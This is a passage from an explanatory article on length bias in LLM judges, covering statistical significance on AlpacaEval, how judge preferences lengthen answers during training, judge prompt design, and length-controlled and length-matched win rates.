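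Ayyagari concludes that gaps of less than 3 percentage points on Arena-Hard, or 0.2 points on MT-Bench's ten-point scale, are too small to show that one model is better. These limits depend on the number of questions and the models compared, and AlpacaEval has no equivalent figure. For two models with win rates near 50% on its 805 questions, a rough calculation gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points on the gap between them if their results are unrelated. If they tend to win and lose on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.5, the margin is about 3.5 points.

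A paired bootstrap gives a better answer for any particular pair:

1. Draw questions at random from the benchmark, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. Calculate both models' win rates on the questions drawn, and note which is ahead.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Treat the models as tied if the one that ranked higher is ahead in fewer than 97.5% of the draws.

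Drawing the same questions for both models matters because a hard question tends to lower both scores. Checking whether the models' separate confidence intervals overlap ignores this and finds too many ties.

If the gap could be chance, there is no lead for length to explain. Length may still be hiding a real difference, since a better model that writes briefly can score the same as a worse one that writes at length. If the gap is larger than chance would produce, the evaluator can compare it with the results of the three-length test. Asking for detail added 8.7 points to Claude 2.1's normal score, so a 6-point lead over it by a model that wrote much longer answers would be suspect, while GPT-4 Turbo's 47-point lead over Alpaca would not.

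One of Ayyagari's comparisons shows how a repeatable result can still depend on length. On AlpacaEval, three judges ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5 in all ten runs. Qwen's answers averaged 2,577 characters and Claude's 1,471. When Ayyagari kept only answers within 25% of the fixed opponent's length, Gemini and Sonnet ranked Claude higher. Repeating the test could not reveal this because the answers were just as long each time.

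A model with longer answers doesn't always win because of their length. Qwen3-Next-80B also beat Qwen3-235B with longer answers, and it stayed ahead with all three judges under both of the length adjustments that Ayyagari tried.

### What models learn from a judge's verdicts

Developers also use judges to train models. The judge compares two answers to the same request and labels the better one as chosen and the other as rejected. A common training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), then makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. If the chosen answers are usually longer, the model can learn to write more, even if the judge preferred them for other reasons.

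In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the model being trained was also the judge. The researchers first trained Llama 2 70B on human-written examples. For each new request, the model then wrote four answers and graded them from 0 to 5. The researchers trained the model on pairs of its highest- and lowest-graded answers, then repeated the process with the improved model.

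| Training round | Average answer on AlpacaEval | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (human-written examples) | 1,092 characters | 9.94% |
| 2 (trained on its own verdicts) | 1,552 characters | 15.38% |
| 3 (trained on its own verdicts again) | 2,552 characters | 20.44% |

By the third round of training, Llama's answers were more than twice as long as in the first, and its win rate had doubled. Claude 2.1's win rate rose more, from 9.2% to 24.4%, without any training, when its instruction changed from concise to detailed. This doesn't prove that longer answers caused Llama's improvement, but it shows that a win rate can rise this much without the model becoming more capable.

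Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed. Three of the researchers also compared each model's answers with a baseline's on 50 requests, without knowing which model wrote which answer, and they too favored the later rounds. That is some evidence of real improvement, though a human preference for longer answers could also have contributed.

The model made no such progress on tests with checkable answers. Between the first and third rounds, its score fell from 60.3 to 57.7 on grade-school mathematics and from 35.5 to 31.9 on factual questions, and barely changed on a broad test of academic knowledge. The researchers had expected little improvement on these tests because their training requests weren't aimed at those skills. The growth in length is more surprising, since the grading instructions reserved the fifth point for answers "without extraneous information".

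This experiment can't show how much of the growth came from the judge, because DPO can lengthen answers by itself. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports a better test, which trains two models on the same answers with labels from different sources. The model trained on GPT-4o's verdicts wrote about 200 characters more on AlpacaEval than the one whose labels favored the answer from the larger model. The paper attributes this to GPT-4o's likely preference for length. The effect is much smaller than the 1,460 characters by which Llama's answers grew, but the rule about model size may also have favored longer answers, which would shrink the difference between the two models.

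Researchers can limit the growth in answer length, but this somewhat lowers the uncorrected win rate. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extends the self-rewarding method and adds a length control. Turning the control off made answers longer and raised the uncorrected win rate, but lowered the length-controlled one. A developer who looked only at the uncorrected win rate would have chosen the wordier model. A simple alternative is to subtract a length penalty from the judge's reward, but this had only a limited effect on answer length in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025).

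More recent training often uses a judge that checks an answer against a list of criteria. This can still encourage longer answers if the list rarely deducts points, because the safest strategy is then to mention everything. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90% of the weight went to criteria that an answer met by including something. Longer answers met more of these criteria, but were no less likely to include things they should have left out.

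In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), language models scored other models' answers to legal and financial questions during training. The average answer grew from about 1,900 tokens on legal questions and 2,400 on financial ones to about 4,900, just below the limit of 5,000. By the end, between 35% and 96% of answers were cut off at the limit. Answers grew longer with every judge tested on those questions, but the training also lacked an effective penalty for drifting from the original model. The researchers caution that they can't separate useful elaboration from an incentive to be wordy.

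Training can also exaggerate a preference for short answers. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) wanted to make a small Chinese model sound less like a machine. A judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, compared pairs of short essays in both orders. When its two verdicts on a pair agreed, it chose the shorter essay 68% of the time.

The judge may often have been right, because the model tended to repeat itself and repetition was the reason the judge cited most. But training on 240 of these pairs cut the median essay length from 237 characters to 75, although the prompt asked for about 300. The two essays in each pair differed by at most 100 characters. When Qian used only pairs that differed by at most 30, the median still fell to 121, perhaps because a conversational style tends to be brief.

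A developer can catch some of this before training by counting how often the chosen answer is the longer one. Qian's result shows that balancing the lengths may not be enough, so the developer should also measure answer length after every round. If it has grown, the developer can, as a control, ask the untrained model for answers of the new length and have the judge score those too, to see what win rate is possible without training.

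## Changing the judge's instructions, procedure or model

Some of GPT-4's preference for long answers may have come from its instructions. Zheng and colleagues' prompt had the judge consider detail and also warned it about length, so a judge that picks the more detailed answer is following the first instruction even if it ignores the second. Rewriting the prompt costs almost nothing, so an evaluator can try it before paying for extra verdicts or replacing the judge.

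### Removing the request for detail

*Natural Language Embedded Programs for Hybrid Language Symbolic Reasoning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) tested a GPT-4 judge with and without this criterion. In the paper's method, a model writes a Python program that prints the answer, instead of answering directly. The paper compared the programs' answers with direct answers on the 80 Vicuna questions. When GPT-4 wrote both, the program's answer was longer on only 24% of questions.

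One judge prompt asked GPT-4 to rate the "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details" of the answers. The other asked only about relevance and accuracy, and ended with "Do not bias on either longer or shorter answers." For each prompt, the researchers calculated

length bias = 2 × |a/N − 0.5|

where N is the number of comparisons and a is the number that the longer answer won. The result is 0% if the longer answer wins half the time, and 100% if it always wins or always loses.

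| Model that wrote the answers | Judge prompt mentions detail | Score of program answers relative to direct answers | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 93% | 73% |
| GPT-4 | No | 105% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 101% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 103% | 10% |

Changing the judge's prompt reversed the result for GPT-4's answers. The program answers scored 7% below the direct answers when detail counted in the judge's scoring, and 5% above them when it didn't. For GPT-3.5's answers, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

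With the request for detail, the longer of GPT-4's two answers won about 86% of the time. Without it, a length bias of 27% could mean that the longer answer won either 63% or 37% of the time, because the formula measures the size of the bias but not its direction. GPT-4 may well have gone from strongly favoring long answers to mildly favoring short ones, since the program answers were mostly shorter and now scored higher.

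We can't attribute the whole change to the word "details", because the other prompt also dropped helpfulness and added the warning about length. The comparison has no human labels, so it can't show which prompt gave better verdicts.

### A prompt that asks for concision

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the DPO training method, compared two GPT-4 judge prompts with human raters on summaries of Reddit posts. The plain prompt asked which summary better covered the most important points. Although this prompt didn't mention detail, GPT-4 preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. Removing a request for detail is therefore not always enough to correct length bias.

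The concise prompt added the condition "without including unimportant or irrelevant details" and the sentence "A good summary is both precise and concise." GPT-4 received the two summaries in each pair in random order, wrote a one-sentence comparison and had to choose a winner. The human raters were 24 volunteers, mostly Stanford students in computer science and related fields, who answered only the plain question.

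The study compared three systems against a model trained with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method. The first was trained with DPO, the second was fine-tuned on human-written summaries, and the third was the same PPO model set to choose its words more randomly, which made its summaries worse.

| | DPO | Fine-tuned model | PPO with added randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, human raters | 58% | 43% | 17% |
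| Win rate, GPT-4 with the plain prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with the concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| GPT-4's agreement with people, plain prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-4's agreement with people, concise prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement between two people | 65% | Not measured | 87% |

The concise prompt brought the win rates of DPO and the fine-tuned model closer to the human figures, while the third model's win rate moved one point further away. The change for DPO matters most because it crossed 50%, turning a narrow loss to PPO under the plain prompt into a win. Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main results on summaries. That choice favored their own method, but the human votes support it.

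However, GPT-4 agreed with people on individual pairs about as often as before. This is possible because errors in opposite directions cancel in a win rate. Let f be the share of judgments in which GPT-4 chose a system's summary and the human chose the opponent's, and m the share in which the reverse happened. Then

GPT-4's win rate − human win rate = f − m

disagreement = f + m

If the win rates and agreement figures cover the same judgments, we can solve for f and m. The published percentages are rounded, so the results could be off by almost a percentage point.

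| System | Errors against it (m), plain prompt | Errors against it (m), concise prompt | Errors in its favor (f), plain prompt | Errors in its favor (f), concise prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 20.5% | 18.5% | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| Fine-tuned model | 19.5% | 16% | 3.5% | 5% |
| PPO with added randomness | 9% | 10% | 5% | 5% |

DPO's win rate rose by 7 points with the concise prompt, but only 2 of those points came from removing errors against DPO. The other 5 came from new errors in its favor. The fine-tuned model's gain looks more genuine because 3.5 of its 5 points came from removing errors, but those 3.5 points represent only about four of the 122 judgments.

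The concise prompt may therefore be good enough for ranking systems but no better than the plain one for labeling training data, where every wrong verdict is a wrong label. The errors may also cancel out less fully when answers are compared with those of a different opponent.

GPT-4's agreement with the human raters couldn't have risen very far in the DPO paper, because two raters agreed with each other only 65% of the time. If each rater independently picks the better summary with the same probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 65% when p is about 77%. Even a perfect judge would then agree with a single rater only about 77% of the time, compared with GPT-4's 67% to 70%.

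Rafailov and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4 chose the longer summary with each prompt, so the study doesn't directly measure a reduction in length bias. Summaries are also meant to be short, and asking the judge to consider concision may do more harm when the user has asked for a full explanation.

### When asking for brevity goes too far

A judge can mistake a short answer for an accurate one. In another example from Rafailov and colleagues, a user asks a chatbot for 7 plus 2. The long answer correctly says nine but then rambles about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method", while the short one wrongly says "11". GPT-4 chose "11", calling it "a direct and accurate answer", although the prompt asked only which answer was more helpful. One example doesn't show how common this mistake is, but telling the judge to value concision could plausibly make it more frequent.

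To check for this, an evaluator needs pairs in which the longer answer should win, such as the long, complete kettle answer against the short, incomplete one. The table shows invented results for 100 such questions.

| Comparison | Complete answer won, plain prompt | Complete answer won, concise prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Short, complete answer against long, incomplete answer | 58 | 80 |
| Long, complete answer against short, incomplete answer | 95 | 70 |

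The concise prompt gains 22 correct verdicts in the top row but loses 25 in the bottom row, so it replaces the judge's bias toward long answers with a bias toward short ones. An evaluator who ran only the top-row comparison would see only the gain and adopt the prompt.

The evaluator can also put sample verdicts in the prompt to show the judge what to reward. Zheng and colleagues tried three samples: a win for answer A, a win for answer B and a tie. With these, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 77.5% of the time when two similar answers swapped places, up from 65%, but the longer prompt cost four times as much. They warned that greater consistency might not mean greater accuracy and that the samples could introduce new biases. If the longer answer won in every sample, for example, the judge might learn to prefer longer answers. They didn't test whether samples in which a short answer wins would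 reduce length bias.

### Separate criteria and lists of required points

An evaluator can have the judge score several criteria instead of giving one overall verdict. *Judging the Judges* tests a rubric in which the judge scores accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth, each from 1 to 5. The rubric changed agreement with human labels on 400 MT-Bench pairs by between −1.0 and +2.2 points, depending on the judge. None of these changes was statistically significant.

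This rubric isn't well suited to reducing length bias. Its completeness and reasoning depth criteria both give a judge reasons to reward extra text, and no criterion rewards concision. The judge also gives its verdict separately from its scores, so it can score the shorter answer higher and still choose the longer one.

A list of required points gives the judge less freedom. The judge marks whether each answer covers each point, and the evaluator calculates the verdict from the marks. If the list is the five kettle steps, the short, complete answer scores 5 and the long, incomplete one scores 3. The history of electric kettles adds nothing to the score unless the judge wrongly counts it as one of the steps.

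Two complete answers will tie even if one contains much more background. The evaluator may want to deduct something for irrelevant text, but a large deduction can make an incomplete answer win. The long kettle answers contain three sentences of background. With a one-point deduction for each, the long, complete answer falls from 5 to 2 and loses to the short, incomplete answer, which has 3. It is safer to compare the required points first and use irrelevant text only to break ties. False or dangerous statements need a separate, heavier penalty.

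This approach takes more work because someone has to write a list for every question. *Judging the Judges* doesn't test a rubric that penalizes irrelevant text, so an evaluator who writes one should try it on pairs like the invented ones in the table above.

### Reasoning first and reference answers

A judge can also work through the question before giving its verdict. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten mathematics questions, showing GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders, for 20 judgments in total. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 judgments with the default prompt, and in 6 when it first solved the problem itself.

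GPT-4 still often copied the mistakes in the answers it was judging. So the researchers had it solve the problem without seeing those answers, then put its solution in the judge prompt as a reference. This reduced the failures to 3. Twenty judgments on ten questions are too few to show that a reference works better than reasoning alone, but both methods clearly did better than the default prompt.

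Although these failures concern wrong mathematics rather than length, a reference might also help with length bias on questions that have a definite answer. With "9" in the prompt, GPT-4 could have rejected "11" by comparing the two. On an open-ended question, a long reference could instead imply that a good answer should be long, and the judge might mark down a short one that covers everything the user needs.

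*Judging the Judges* measures how reasoning affects length preference. It tests an instruction to analyze the answers step by step before giving a verdict, and a combined method that adds the five-criterion rubric and a position swap. The tables below show the change from a minimal prompt. The length score comes from the 50 expanded pairs described earlier, and an increase means a stronger preference for the longer answer.

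| Judge, reasoning first | Agreement on MT-Bench (points) | Accuracy on LLMBar (points) | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.2 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +7.2 | +13.0 | +0.18 |
| GPT-4o | +0.4 | +3.0 | +0.30 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +1.0 | +4.0 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +2.0 | +3.0 | +0.08 |

| Judge, combined method | Agreement on MT-Bench (points) | Accuracy on LLMBar (points) | Length score |
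|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.5 | −7.0 | −0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +11.5 | +4.0 | +0.26 |
| GPT-4o | +0.7 | −8.1 | +0.32 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +4.5 | −13.0 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +7.5 | +1.0 | +0.12 |

Both methods increased the length score of four of the five judges. Claude agreed with people far more often under the combined method, but it also switched from slightly favoring shorter answers to slightly favoring longer ones. The paper suggests that elaborate prompts may lead judges to see longer answers as more thorough. If so, asking for analysis gives the judge more opportunities to credit extra text.

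The length results are less certain than the gains in agreement. Switching only eight of 50 verdicts from the shorter answer to the longer would produce GPT-4o's increase of 0.32. The gains in agreement for Claude and Flash under the combined method come from 400 pairs, and both remain significant after correction for multiple tests. The other MT-Bench gains in the second table are weaker or could be due to chance.

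The paper's main recommendation is Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined method, which had the highest agreement with people (71.0%) and cost about a tenth of a cent per verdict. But the same method raised Flash's length score from 0.24 to 0.36, so someone who used it to compare a concise model with a wordy one could get a stronger length bias than with the minimal prompt. The paper reports that no method it tested reduced the preference for length across all the judges.

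### Why a position swap can help on one test and hurt on another

Judging a pair again with the answers' positions swapped makes the verdict more reliable, but it does little about length bias. A judge that always prefers the longer answer will choose it both times.

On MT-Bench, the swap raised the five judges' agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On 200 LLMBar pairs, where one answer follows the instruction and the other often only looks better, the swap lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Much of the difference comes from ties.

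People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties. With the minimal prompt, every judge except Claude called a tie in only 3% or 4% of cases. GPT-4o called 14 ties and people called 97, so it could have matched at most 79% of the human labels. When a judge sees each pair in both orders, split verdicts count as ties, and people also called some of those pairs ties.

LLMBar has no ties, so a split, where the judge picks a different answer after the order is swapped, counts as an error. Suppose a judge picks the right answer in both orders on 65 of 100 pairs, the wrong one in both orders on 15, and splits on 20. It would be right on about 75 pairs if the evaluator ran only one order, chosen at random, but on 65 if the evaluator ran both. Accuracy falls by half the split rate, so GPT-4o's loss of 11.1 points implies that it split on roughly 22% of the pairs.

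The judge hasn't become worse at recognizing the right answer, since it would still score 75 if a tie counted as half a correct verdict. The splits do little harm in a win rate that counts ties as half a win. If the evaluator needs a winner for every pair, for instance to label training data, sending split pairs to a person or a stronger judge is better than recording them as ties.

### Several judges

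Combining several judges helps when they make different mistakes, but length bias is often a mistake they share. In the earlier example of 200 labeled pairs, the judge that leaned toward length disagreed with people on 10% of the pairs where they chose the longer answer and 40% where they chose the shorter. Suppose three such judges vote, and their errors within each group are independent. For an individual error rate e, the majority is wrong with probability

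3e²(1 − e) + e³

The error rates fall to 2.8% and 35.2%. Overall agreement with people rises from 78% to 84%, but the error gap grows slightly, from 0.30 to 0.32. Voting raises the error rate on any group of pairs where each judge is wrong more often than right. If each judge erred on 60% of the pairs where people chose the shorter answer, the majority would err on 65%. An evaluator who looked only at overall agreement would miss both the wider gap and the higher error rate.

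*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these shared errors from quality without human labels. It treats each judge's score as a mixture of the answer's quality and hidden "confounders", such as length, that affect several judges at once.

1. Collect scores from all the judges on the same answers.
2. Calculate the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix, which shows how strongly each pair of judges is linked after accounting for the others.
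3. Split this matrix into a part with few entries, which represents direct links between particular judges, and a part that represents influences shared across judges.
4. Treat the strongest shared influence as quality and the rest as confounders.
5. Weight the judges' scores by how closely each judge follows the quality influence.

The fourth step is risky when nearly all the judges strongly prefer long answers, because the strongest influence they share could then be length, or a mixture of length and quality. Zhao and colleagues say the rule works when quality is the main influence the judges share. When it may not be, they suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify which influence reflects quality.

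The tests of CARE used 11 to 20 small models as judges. CARE had the lowest error on all six sets of numerical scores, and a version of it had the highest accuracy on five of six classification and preference sets. On pairs from Chatbot Arena, majority voting was right 51.7% of the time and the better version of CARE 58.0%. On a set of Reddit preferences, one version reached 69.5% and the other 54.3%, compared with 62.6% for majority voting. An evaluator would need some labeled pairs to know which version to use.

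One confounder that the method found in the scores given to peer reviews had a correlation of 0.49 with review length. This supports the idea that judges respond to length in similar ways, although Zhao and colleagues caution that such correlations don't establish a cause. Their robustness tests added emojis, formatting and fake citations to answers, but no padding. The gains therefore show better overall accuracy and don't measure how much length bias remains.

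### Choosing another judge model

Replacing the judge can change the length preference more than rewriting its prompt. With the same minimal prompt, the length scores of Llama and Claude in *Judging the Judges* differed by 0.56, while the largest change from any prompt in the tables above was 0.32. But the judge with the lowest length score may be worse in other ways. With that prompt, Claude agreed with people on 58% of MT-Bench pairs, the lowest of the five judges.

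A new judge may also have preferences that the old one lacked, such as GPT-6 Luna's preference for Anthropic's models. The evaluator should compare candidate judges on pairs of answers that resemble the real task, and measure each judge's accuracy separately from how much answer length affects its verdicts. The same applies to a new prompt for the old judge.

After choosing a judge and a prompt, the evaluator has to use them to judge every model again. If one model's win rate comes from the old setup and another's from the new, the difference between the win rates may come from the change in setup. The evaluator should also settle on the prompt before seeing which model it favors, because in the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Rafailov and colleagues, the choice of prompt changed whether the researchers' own method came out ahead.

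## Adjusting win rates for length

If a judge still prefers longer answers even with the best available prompt, the evaluator can correct the win rate afterwards. The best-known correction is the length-controlled win rate, which Dubois and colleagues introduced for AlpacaEval in 2024. It estimates the win rate a model would have if its answers were as long as its opponent's. The calculation needs only the existing verdicts and the length of each answer.

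### How the correction works

Dubois and colleagues assume that a verdict depends on which model wrote the answer, how its length compares with the opponent's, and how difficult the question is for the opponent. They combine these in a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting an outcome with two possible values. The probability that model m beats opponent b on question x is

logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

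where logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). This function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%.

The first term, θ_m − θ_b, measures how well the model does against the opponent apart from length. In the second term, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the opponent's, s is the standard deviation of that difference across the questions, and φ is the strength of the length effect. In the third term, γ_x is the difficulty of the question, and ψ_m − ψ_b is how much the model's chances depend on it. For example, the opponent might be much better at coding than at other tasks. Accounting for this makes the other estimates more precise.

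Dividing d by s expresses the length difference in standard deviations, so the scale is the same whether the evaluator counts words or characters. The tanh function then maps the result to a value between −1 and 1. A difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76, two become 0.96 and three become 0.995. Dubois and colleagues chose tanh because they expected extra length to have strongly diminishing returns.

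The formula also keeps two useful properties of an ordinary win rate. A model compared with itself scores exactly 50%, and if A's rate against B is 30%, B's rate against A is 70%.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Use the verdicts on every model in the leaderboard to estimate the difficulty of each question.
2. Hold those difficulties fixed and estimate the other coefficients for one model at a time.
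3. Set the length term to zero and calculate the probability that the model wins each question.
4. Average these probabilities.

Because the second step treats each model separately, adding a new model doesn't change the scores of the old ones.

Suppose there is no instruction term, the model term is −0.4, the length coefficient is 1.0, and every answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's.

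As judged: logistic(−0.4 + 1.0 × 0.76) = logistic(0.36) = 59%

Corrected: logistic(−0.4) = 40%

The model wins most of its comparisons, but the regression attributes its lead to the length of its answers.

### What changed on AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues applied the correction to the six models they had asked for concise, normal and detailed answers. The table gives the length-controlled rates.

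| Model | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.8% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 4.5% | 5.9% | 6.8% |

Before the length adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's scores ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% across the three prompts. After the adjustment, Mixtral's scores hardly change between prompts. The variation across prompts, relative to each model's average score, fell from about 25% to 10%.

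The improvement is less impressive in percentage points. The gap between Claude 2.1's concise and detailed answers fell only from 15.2 points to 12.1, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew from 5.4 to 6.2. Claude's detailed answers still scored 6.6 points higher than Mixtral's normal ones. As with the uncorrected scores, some of the remaining gaps may reflect real differences in quality.

The correction moved some models a long way on the public leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Its answers averaged 1,140 characters, compared with 2,049 for GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral Large rose ten places and Claude 3 Opus rose five. The three open models that had scored above Claude with much longer answers fell eight places each.

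Dubois and colleagues tested whether the length-adjusted ranking was better by comparing it with Chatbot Arena's ranking of 38 models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, which for 38 models corresponds to the typical error falling from about four places to about two. A bootstrap test of the increase gave p = 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

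### Two simpler corrections and a way to cheat

Dubois and colleagues also tested two simpler methods. For the first, the length-balanced win rate, they split the questions by whether the model's answer was longer or shorter than the opponent's, calculated a win rate for each group and averaged the two. Suppose a model wins 64 of the 80 questions on which its answer is longer and 6 of the 20 on which it is shorter. Its ordinary win rate is 70%, but its length-balanced win rate is (80% + 30%) / 2 = 55%.

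A length-normalized win rate is the ordinary win rate divided by a function of the average difference in length. It is easy to calculate, but it no longer behaves like a win rate. For example, two models' scores against each other may not add up to 100%.

| Method | Variation across length prompts | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Points gained by cutting answers short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary win rate) | 26% | 0.94 | 0 |
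| Length-balanced | 15% | 0.95 | 40.8 |
| Length-normalized | 15% | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 0.98 | 8.5 |

The last column comes from an attempt to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut almost all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the opponent's and about as long. The shortened answers lost, so the ordinary win rate was 3.7%. But because every loss now came with a very short answer, the regression attributed the losses to length and gave a corrected win rate of 25.9%.

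To limit this, they added regularization, a penalty for large values of φ. The regression then attributes poor results to the model first and uses length only to explain the rest. This lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, and they report that it made no noticeable difference to models that weren't cheating.

Even without the penalty, the trick wouldn't have helped GPT-4. The three older versions of GPT-4 on the leaderboard had corrected rates between 30.2% and 38.1% with their answers intact, all higher than 25.9%. The length-balanced rate is easier to exploit. It rose to 44.5%, about what we would expect if the few intact answers won 89% of the time and the shortened ones never won, since each group counts for half.

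### When a model's answers are all long

The regression can separate a model's quality from the effect of length only if the model's answers are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than its opponent's. Statisticians call this requirement "positivity". D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether it is met.

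The invented case above violates it. With every answer one standard deviation longer, a model term of −0.4 and a length coefficient of 1.0 predict a 59% win rate. A model term of 0.36 and a length coefficient of 0 predict the same. The corrected rate is 40% in the first case and 59% in the second, and no number of verdicts on such answers could show which is right. The penalty on φ would favor the second, leaving the win rate almost uncorrected. (If the difference were identical on every question, s would be zero and the formula couldn't be calculated at all. With nearly identical differences, it gives a number, but a poor one.)

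D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that this happened in one of their own experiments. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on answers from a stronger model, and its answers grew by 1,883 characters on average. The model's length-controlled win rate rose by 7.0 points, the second-largest gain among 20 training runs. On MixEval-Hard, a test with known answers, it gained at most 2.5 points on one version and 5.1 on another, while their best run gained 7.7 and 6.0.

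This is weak evidence, because the two tests measure different things and other runs with even longer answers didn't score well. One run added over 12,000 characters and lost 22 points. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say only that the correction may have failed.

Length-controlled win rates can still change with answer length, as Hu and colleagues found when they had GPT-4 Turbo answer the AlpacaEval questions at five lengths. As the average answer grew from 146 words to 708, the length-controlled rate rose from 43.8% to 54.3%. At 913 words, it dropped to 36.2%, although the uncorrected rate fell by only 4 percentage points. Nearly all of those answers must have been longer than the opponent's, which averaged 364 words, so the regression had little basis for estimating how they would do at equal length.

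D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest asking such a model for shorter or longer answers, so that the regression has a wider range of lengths to compare. Those answers may differ from the model's usual ones in more than length. Before asking for them, an evaluator can count how often the model's answer is shorter than the opponent's. If it is shorter on only 10 of 805 questions, the correction is based on very little data.

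### Whether equal length is the right target

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that a model's length-controlled win rate can still change when it is asked for answers of different lengths. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey word limits, then had it answer the AlpacaEval questions under tighter and looser limits. Its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%, and at the best limit this small model matched Mistral Medium.

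A developer could exploit this variation by trying several limits and publishing the best score, whether the correction is incomplete or some of the answers were better.

The paper also objects to equal length as a goal. A request such as "Give me information about Coco Gauff" could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on whether the user is listening to a voice assistant or preparing an article. Correcting every answer to the length GPT-4 Turbo happened to choose is an arbitrary way to decide how long it should be. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the evaluator wants to compare answers as if they had the same length.

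Adjusting for length does the most harm when a question needs a long answer. If someone asks for a full guide to replacing a boiler and only one of the two answers includes the safety checks, that answer is better and will probably be longer. Removing the effect of length then removes some of the credit it deserves for including them.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes putting a word limit in the question. For each of 802 AlpacaEval questions, the researchers collected answers from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large. The shortest of the three became the opponent's answer, and its length became the limit. A model that exceeds the limit loses automatically. Otherwise, the judge compares the two answers as usual, without seeing the limit.

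This removes the reward for writing more. The opponent's answer is already as long as the limit allows, so a preference for length can only count against the model under test. But the score also depends on how often the model keeps to the limit, not just on the quality of its answers. Llama 3 70B won 38.5% of its comparisons and GPT-4o won 35.7%, largely because GPT-4o broke the limit on 39.0% of questions and Llama on 10.2%. Among answers within the limit, GPT-4o won about 59% and Llama about 43%. These last two win rates cover different sets of questions, so they are only a rough guide, but they are worth reporting alongside the overall score.

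### Opponents matched for length

Hu and colleagues proposed comparing answers of similar length instead of correcting the win rate afterward. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has five GPT-4 Turbo answers to each AlpacaEval question, one in each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge compares a model's answer with the GPT-4 Turbo answer from the same band.

They tested the method with human raters. The table covers three sets of GPT-4 answers, the last from a prompt that combined requests for detail, relevance and logic. "Ordinary" means the standard AlpacaEval opponent, and "matched" means an opponent in the same length band.

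| GPT-4's answers | People, ordinary | Length-controlled rate | People, matched | Judge, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

The length-controlled rate in the second column estimates what would happen if the answers were equally long. Hu and colleagues compare it with the first column, find gaps of up to 24 points, and conclude that length control departs badly from human preferences. That comparison is unfair because the people in the first column saw answers of different lengths. The third column is a better standard, and against it the errors fall to 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points.

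Length control still does worse than matching, especially on concise answers. When Llama 3 70B wrote concisely, people preferred its answers to matched ones 7.2% of the time, but its length-controlled win rate was 25.7%. For Qwen1.5-72B, the figures were 8.6% and 31.0%. Concise answers are rarely longer than the opponent's, so a lack of overlap in length may explain some of these errors.

With matched opponents, the judge's win rate was within 1.2 points of the human one in all nine comparisons, three for each model. This is surprisingly close, because with 805 questions, ordinary disagreements between a judge and people could easily move a win rate by a point or two. However, it shows only that the totals agree. A judge can match a human win rate while getting many individual pairs wrong, as Rafailov and colleagues showed in their test of concise prompts.

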